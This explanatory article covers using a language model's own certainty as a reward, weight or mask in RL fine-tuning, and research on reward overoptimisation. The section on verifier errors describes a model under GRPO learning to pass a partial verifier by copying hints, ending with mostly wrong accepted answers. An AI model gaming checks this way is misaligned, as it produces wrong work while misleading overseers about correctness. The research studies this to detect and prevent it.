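# A model's own certainty as a reward, weight or mask in reinforcement learning, and the problem of overoptimisation

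## How reward-based fine-tuning works and how a model's certainty is measured

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, digit or punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is drawn according to those probabilities. Its initial training teaches it to predict existing text. Developers then usually fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete output it samples during training a rollout.

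The reward may come from a second model that imitates human judgements, or from an outside check such as a known answer or a test suite, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Both take effort to build. The policy's own certainty takes almost no extra effort to obtain, because the model already computes probabilities each time it writes a token. A growing number of methods use this certainty in place of an outside score or alongside one. Whether this makes training more stable or only adds another proxy that can be overoptimised depends on how the fine-tuning algorithms use a score and on what the certainty measures capture.

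### From preferences to a reward

The standard pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers, which produced a starting policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected output (nine outputs make 36 pairs).

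These pairs train a reward model, a language model whose last layer produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between the two rewards therefore represents the log odds that a person would prefer one output to the other. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means a probability of about 88%. In a test that split the labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward was a rough proxy for human preference from the start.

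In the last stage the policy answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

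$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value. The log ratio in the training objective, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is exactly the divergence of the policy from the reference model. If the policy has come to give some output four times the probability that the reference model gives it, that output loses $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$, of its reward. (For a single output the log ratio can be negative although the divergence cannot, so some programs use an estimate that never falls below zero. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward models, uses half the squared log ratio.)

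Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which further training raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. One reason it can help, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is that it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The right strength depends on how good the reward is. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models of 70 billion parameters, because a better reward model should be harder to overoptimise. In those experiments, training for more than one pass over the prompts brought no gain and occasionally ended in complete collapse.

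Recent work on mathematics and code often omits the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out of the objective. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also leaves it out when training a model on certainty alone. Omitting the penalty is easier to defend when the reward comes from a test suite than when it comes from the policy itself.

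### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models change the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. The update makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline and how much they let a single update change the model.

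Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a separate value model to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, which yields an advantage $\hat A_t$ for every token. It then compares the token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the rollout. Calling this ratio $\rho_t$, PPO maximises

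$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage no longer increases the objective once that probability has grown by 20%. The clip limits each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), points out that PPO needs a lot of computing resources because the value model is usually about as large as the policy. A certainty signal can be all or part of PPO's reward, or it can multiply the advantages of particular tokens.

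Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling of rollouts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from a mathematical fact about the KL-penalised objective: the best possible policy for a reward $r$ has a closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

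with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting this into the reward model's loss makes $Z(x)$ cancel, since both outputs of a pair answer the same prompt, and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

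Let $m$ be the margin inside the brackets. The gradient of each pair's loss is scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Plain DPO therefore already weights pairs by the policy's own probabilities, giving less weight to those the policy has already separated. A further certainty signal can decide which pairs enter the data set, or multiply the loss on each of them. DPO has no explicit reward to overoptimise, but *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced it, raises the question of whether a slight decline in performance in one of its experiments was another form of overoptimisation.

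Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling but drops the value model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

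$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

In the basic version, every token in the rollout receives this same advantage, and PPO's clipping is also applied. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual form also puts the KL term directly into the loss. The textbook adds that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other rollouts for the same prompt. A certainty signal can serve as $r_i$, rescale $A_i$, or determine which tokens in the rollout contribute to the update.

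Dividing by the standard deviation means that GRPO can turn tiny differences in certainty into large updates. Suppose that one of four rollouts is correct and a verifiable reward gives 1, 0, 0, 0. The advantages are about 1.73 for the correct rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. If the reward is instead a certainty score, and the four scores are 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The resulting updates are of the same order as those for right and wrong answers, even though the differences in certainty may be noise. A certainty reward also continues to produce updates when all rollouts are correct, whereas a verifiable reward produces none because every rollout receives the same reward.

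### Measures of certainty

In these methods, certainty means how concentrated the policy's probabilities are, over either next tokens or final answers. Four measures of certainty are computed from the next-token distribution. Let $p_t$ be that distribution at position $t$ of an $n$-token output, over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens.

Token entropy is the classic measure of spread:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_t(j) \log p_t(j).$$

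The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Averaging the entropy over the positions in an output and flipping the sign gives a certainty score for the whole output.

Self-certainty is the average divergence of the next-token distribution from a uniform one. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, defined it as

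$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\, p_t(j)\big),$$

where $U$ gives every token the probability $1/V$. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so tokens that the model would hardly ever write contribute next to nothing. Self-certainty weights all vocabulary entries equally, which lets the many very improbable ones dominate the sum. It also has no upper limit.

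Length-normalised log-probability uses only the tokens $y_t$ that the policy actually wrote:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t(y_t).$$

Some papers call the average log-probability of an output's tokens trajectory-level entropy, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative. When the policy samples directly from $p_t$, the expected value of each term is the negative entropy at that position, so the average is a noisier estimate of token entropy, with the sign reversed. Without the division by $n$, every extra token would lower the score, so shorter outputs would tend to score higher.

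The top-two gap, or probability disparity, is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, averaged over positions. Some methods compute it only over the tokens of the final answer.

A four-token vocabulary is enough to show that these measures can disagree. Take one distribution with a clear favourite, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and one that is a coin-flip between two tokens, (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). With natural logarithms, the values are:

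| Measure | Clear favourite | Coin-flip | More certain by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.94 | 0.79 | Coin-flip |
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 1.27 | Coin-flip |
| Top-two gap | 0.6 | 0 | Clear favourite |

The self-certainty of the clear favourite is $-\tfrac14(\ln 2.8 + 3\ln 0.4) \approx 0.43$, and that of the coin-flip is $-\tfrac14(2\ln 1.96 + 2\ln 0.04) \approx 1.27$. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two tokens at 0.01. Cutting each of them to 0.001 and splitting the freed probability evenly between the other two raises self-certainty to about 2.42, even though those two are still equally likely. So two of the three measures reward a policy for making some tokens very unlikely, even if it doesn't favour any one of the rest.

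Kang and colleagues nevertheless had an empirical reason to prefer self-certainty. They drew 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the mathematics part of the LiveBench benchmark, and used each measure to pick the best of the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Only self-certainty's picks kept improving up to 64, while the others levelled off or declined after 16. The other measures also gave higher scores to longer answers, and on a separate benchmark perplexity gave better ratings to outputs that contained no answer, many of which came from repetition or runaway reasoning. Still, self-certainty was a modest guide to correctness. The most self-certain of 32 answers was right 22.0% of the time, against 17.7% for the first usable answer and 26.3% for the most common one.

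Taking the most common answer relies on a different kind of certainty, agreement among sampled answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways to turn this agreement into a score, from a plain majority vote to a measure of how consistent the intermediate reasoning is. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every rollout whose final answer matches the most common answer in the group and 0 to the rest. A softer version gives each rollout the share of the group that reached an equivalent answer, $|C(y)|/G$, where $C(y)$ is the cluster of answers with the same meaning. If ten of sixteen rollouts end in 42, each of those ten scores 1 under majority voting and 0.625 under the softer rule. Rollouts can all agree even when token entropy is high, since a policy may reach one answer through many differently worded routes. However, measuring agreement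 requires a program to compare the answers, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays or computer code.

Finally, a model can write a confidence level, such as "90%", as part of its answer. The policy generates this number as tokens, like the rest of the answer, so training can change it without changing how concentrated the policy's probabilities are elsewhere in the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore treat stated confidence as a separate quantity from likelihood and entropy, and warn that the three may rank outputs differently.

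### Reward, weight and mask

The same certainty score can serve as a reward, a weight or a mask. As a reward, it is the only thing that training maximises, with no outside check. As a weight, it multiplies what an output, pair or token contributes to an update whose direction another reward sets. A mask is a weight of zero or one, so it drops some contributions and leaves the rest unchanged.

The effect of certainty on a confident wrong answer depends on whether certainty is used as a reward, a weight or a mask. Under a certainty reward, a wrong rollout with above-average certainty gets a positive advantage and becomes more probable. If a verifiable reward sets the advantage and certainty only multiplies it, the same rollout still has a negative advantage, and greater certainty makes the correction stronger. A mask would keep the correction if it drops uncertain rollouts and lose it if it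 drops confident ones, but it would not turn the penalty into a bonus.

That protection depends on whether a method multiplies by the certainty weight before or after GRPO normalises the rewards. In a group of two correct rollouts, a verifiable reward gives each rollout 1, so both advantages are zero. If the method multiplies those rewards by certainty weights of 1.0 and 0.2 before normalisation, the advantages become +1 and −1. Training then makes a correct answer less likely because the policy was unsure of it, so within that group the weight acts as a reward for certainty. Multiplying after normalisation avoids this.

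The reward model and the policy each have their own certainty, and it also matters which one a method uses. The further apart a reward model scores two outputs, the closer its predicted preference is to 0% or 100%. This certainty is about what people would prefer and is based on human labels. If the reward model is frozen, its certainty for a given pair of outputs stays fixed while the policy trains. The policy's certainty is about its own next token or answer, and training directly changes the probabilities used to measure it. A rise in the policy's certainty during training is therefore weak evidence that the outputs have improved, particularly if certainty was the reward.

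### Calibration, and what certainty tracks besides being right

Using certainty as a stand-in for correctness assumes that the two are linked. The strictest link is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is correct on four in five of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. A common summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Entropy and self-certainty are not percentages, so they must be mapped onto a probability scale before their calibration can be measured. Yang and colleagues likewise would not read entropy or log-probability as a probability of being right without further calibration.

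Calibration alone is not enough for training. A model that gives 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. GRPO needs a score that ranks better rollouts above worse ones for the same question.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured that ability directly. They sampled about 660,000 responses from five open models (two from the Qwen3 family, two from Gemma 4, and GPT-OSS-20B) on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They scored how well average certainty ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question, and how well it ranks questions the model mostly gets right above those it mostly gets wrong. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance.

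For self-certainty, which they computed over the 20 most probable tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, the figure was about 0.73 between questions and about 0.62 between answers to the same question. Negative entropy did worse, at 0.66 and 0.53. Pooling answers to different questions can hide the weaker result within each question. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one question has nine right answers out of ten, with all ten scoring 1, and another has one right answer out of ten, with all ten scoring 0. Pooled together, the scores rank right above wrong 90% of the time (counting ties as half), but within either question they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A high certainty score is in good part a sign that the question was easy. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same question, so Intuitor, a method that trains on self-certainty alone, has to rely on the weaker, within-question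 signal.

Some of the gap comes from which questions are compared. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong can raise the between-question figure, but it cannot count towards the within-question figure, which requires both right and wrong answers to the same question. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with mixed results (865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question), the between-question figure for self-certainty fell to 0.66, and its lead over the within-question figure was no longer statistically clear. Certainty therefore looks worse at judging difficulty, but no better at ranking answers to the same question, where the figure remains 0.62.

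The averages also hide large differences between models. On Qwen3-8B, self-certainty scored 0.67 within questions, while negative entropy was at chance, 0.50. On the smaller Gemma model the two were nearly equal, at about 0.66. On GPT-OSS-20B no measure did much better than chance. So the success of a certainty reward on one model is poor evidence that it will work on another, and results with one measure are poor evidence about methods that use a different one.

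Certainty partly reflects features of the text that are unrelated to reasoning. Averaged over all five models, self-certainty was 11.7 on tokens made of ordinary words, 15.3 on punctuation and formatting, 16.4 on mathematical symbols and 19.5 on digits. In words that the model splits into two tokens, the first scored 12.2 and the second 18.2, presumably because the beginning of a word leaves few ways to finish it. An output with more digits and formatting can therefore have a higher average score. Zhou and colleagues only scored responses from fixed models, so they did not observe a policy exploiting this, but a policy trained on the scores could. Of two simple corrections, ignoring the later pieces of words did not consistently improve the rankings, while giving each type of token equal weight brought small gains for most models.

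The usefulness of certainty also depended on where in the response it was measured. Roughly the first 1,000 tokens already contained most of the information about how hard the question was, but short openings barely helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Tokens near the end were more useful for that, though even those of the final answer reached only 0.63 on average with the best-performing measure, the gap in log-probability between the first and the twentieth most probable token. When Zhou and colleagues set the number of samples per question by certainty early in the response and weighted a majority vote by certainty over the last 500 tokens, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.5%. With plain majority voting, setting the number of samples this way had cut generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

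## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

Certainty scores and learned reward models are both imperfect proxies for quality. Researchers have worked with reward models for longer, and the clearest measurements of overoptimisation come from that work. They have since found the same pattern in DPO, which has no separate reward model, and in training on automatic checks.

### The gold-reward experiment

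Finding the point where quality starts to fall would require human ratings from many stages of training, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of human raters. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time and tracked the gold score without using it in the optimisation.

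They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws $n$ outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. PPO changes the policy itself, and most of these runs had no KL penalty. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 outputs and 10 for the best of 60,000.

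With both methods the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ represents the gain from optimisation and $b$ how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a gold score of $a^2/4b$. It returns to the starting score at twice that distance. (One caption in the paper labels $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ with a gold score of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$, and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance.

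With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ would peak at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. The gain would disappear at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million. It is therefore hard to move far from the initial policy with best-of-$n$, whereas PPO can keep moving the policy for as long as training lasts.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they extended the data to $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they expect it to fail near $d = 0$.

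A larger proxy gave a higher peak, mainly because $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one and had almost the same gap between its proxy and gold scores.

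PPO needed far more KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ did, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms, because a policy can change a great deal without affecting either score, or exploit the proxy after changing very little.

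### What the KL penalty changed

In a separate set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. Policies at the same divergence had the same gold score whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more generally, a KL penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak gold score but cannot raise that peak.

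Collecting fresh human judgements during training and retraining the reward model on them can improve the reward and so raise the gold score. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and distances add up. The PPO formula then gains an extra term, $b\,d \log k$. With four stages, the gold score at the distance where single-stage training peaks would be about 2.4 times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. A certainty reward also changes during training, but these changes add no new information about quality.

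### Why the gold score falls

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error in the proxy explains only part of it. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

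$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. That is disappointing, but quality still rises with the proxy and never turns down.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may give high scores to any long answer, even one far longer than any in that data. Length is the standard example of a feature that can mislead the proxy in this way, and confident wording is another. In the two formulas, noise mostly reduces $a$, while these failures on unfamiliar text mostly determine $b$.

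Individual prompts do not always follow the average curves. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from the first ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. A few spot checks during training could therefore easily miss overoptimisation or suggest it where there is none.

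The gold score itself comes from a model trained on human choices. Any error that the gold reward model shares with its human labellers, such as preferring answers that merely look right, counts as true quality in this experiment.

### The same curve without a reward model

The paper that introduced DPO left open whether it too can be overoptimised. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven settings of the coefficient that limits divergence from the reference model. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the data set.

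With all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Runs with a loose limit did best after a quarter of the data, then declined as the divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, and the larger ones were less affected. IPO was the most robust, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Its loss may explain this. Let $m$ be the margin between the preferred and rejected outputs. DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO's loss, $(m-1)^2$, is smallest at a margin of 1 and penalises wider margins.

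Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence itself. A quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The experiments therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but they don't establish which of the two formulas describes it better.

A policy trained with DPO can overoptimise because it contains an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which comes from DPO's derivation. The loss depends only on the difference in this reward between the two outputs in each training pair, so it does not directly constrain outputs that appear in no pair. If training lowers the probabilities of both outputs in a pair while keeping the right gap between them, the freed probability has to go to outputs that nobody has compared, because the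 probabilities of all outputs must sum to one.

Suppose there are three possible answers. One labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody has seen $y_3$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), but also one with (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which almost always writes $y_3$. Rafailov and colleagues also built a small artificial task with a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the two known sequences fell.

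Overoptimisation is hard to detect from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate, and for IPO the relation disappeared once Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size. The probability of preferred outputs fell during both the early improvement and the later decline, so a fall is not a clear sign of overoptimisation either. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation, so length was not the only feature that training exploited.

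### When reward errors have heavy tails

Stopping optimisation early works if quality declines gradually. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not solve overoptimisation when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

A policy can behave like the reference model except that, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, it writes an output whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold $t$. This raises the average reward by about $\varepsilon t$. If the reference model writes such an output with probability $q(t)$, the new policy's divergence from it is at most $\varepsilon \log \frac{1}{q(t)}$.

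Now suppose the tail is heavy, with $q(t) = 1/t^2$. For a threshold of one million and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the average reward rises by about 1,000, while the divergence is below 0.03. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.0015. Raising the coefficient does not help, because a higher threshold with a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a larger gain and a smaller divergence. If the errors are independent of quality and quality itself has no heavy tail, nearly all outputs above the threshold score that high because of an error. These outputs are no better than average, so the reward rises without a gain in quality.

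With a normal distribution this trick fails. Raising the average of a normally distributed reward by $m$ standard deviations requires a divergence of at least $m^2/2$, so the divergence grows faster than the gain and the penalty limits how far the reward can rise. The greatest possible gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to that square root, as they would if the tails were light. This is only weak evidence of light tails, since PPO may not have found the most extreme outputs. A real reward model also has a highest score for outputs of limited length, so no gain can be infinite, but a small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee that a policy is safe from overoptimisation.

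### Exploiting a verifier

A check against a known answer or a test suite can accept wrong outputs, as a reward model can, though it seems harder to fool. For example, code may pass every test but fail on inputs the tests don't cover. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied what happens to such errors, which they call hacks, during reinforcement learning.

In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, the model had to replace each of six digits according to a rule table and write out the twelve resulting digits. A response was correct only if all twelve were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained an error, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture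 of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They named this setting N40 after the percentage of rejected answers.

After 20 rounds of GRPO, results on test prompts had changed as follows:

| N40, average of five runs | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks among accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

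Correctness fell in all five runs. The share of correct responses equals the acceptance rate times the share of accepted responses that are not hacks, so it falls when that second share shrinks faster than acceptance grows. GRPO can't prevent this, since a correct response and a hack in the same group receive the same reward and therefore the same advantage. In a second mixture with fewer rejected answers, acceptance again rose, from 80.5% to 98.8%, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

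The experiment was tiny and used no KL penalty. It trained only a small set of added weights on a model with half a billion parameters, and each run sampled 320 responses. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy hints, so the result shows that GRPO can amplify a known hack, not that the model would have discovered it. Whether amplification occurs depends on how common hacks are at the start. In simpler simulations with a fixed list of responses, correctness kept improving when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined from the beginning at 50%.

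Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training cannot, in general, show whether the verifier has accepted wrong responses, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. The record includes the policy's parameters and probabilities, so any certainty measure computed from them has the same limit. Certainty may still help in practice, but only to the extent that it was already linked to correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that this link is modest among answers to the same question.

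Outside information about correctness removes the limit. Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to push the policy away from hacks. N40 ended with 95.2% correct responses after about 72 checks per run. This version of the correction first removed any part of the push that would have lowered the acceptance rate. A version without that step ended about as well, at 96.1%, but improved more slowly at first when every accepted response was checked.

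### Lowering the reward where the reward model is unsure

If overoptimisation happens where a reward model is wrong, one remedy is to lower the reward where the model is likely to be wrong. A single reward model gives only a number, with no indication of how reliable it is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, therefore trained several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The first takes the mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

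$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k).$$

Suppose that five reward models give answer A the scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and answer B the scores 4.0, 3.5, 3.8, 0.2 and 1.0. The choice of rule decides which answer training favours:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Worst case | 1.9 | 0.2 | A |
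| Uncertainty-weighted, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2.0 | 1.25 | A |

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in most tests, five proxies of 44 million parameters each. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between people. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but using the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

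PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2 and lowered performance considerably. The ensemble therefore made the reward itself harder to exploit, which the penalty alone had not done in Gao and colleagues' runs.

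Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an output as a random variable with distribution $p$ and imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The reward that remains after the adversary's best move is

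$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the formula gives the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta$, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$. An optimistic version of the derivation has no adversary, and in it uncertainty raises the reward. Choosing to lower the reward instead makes sense because training pushes the policy towards outputs whose reward is overestimated.

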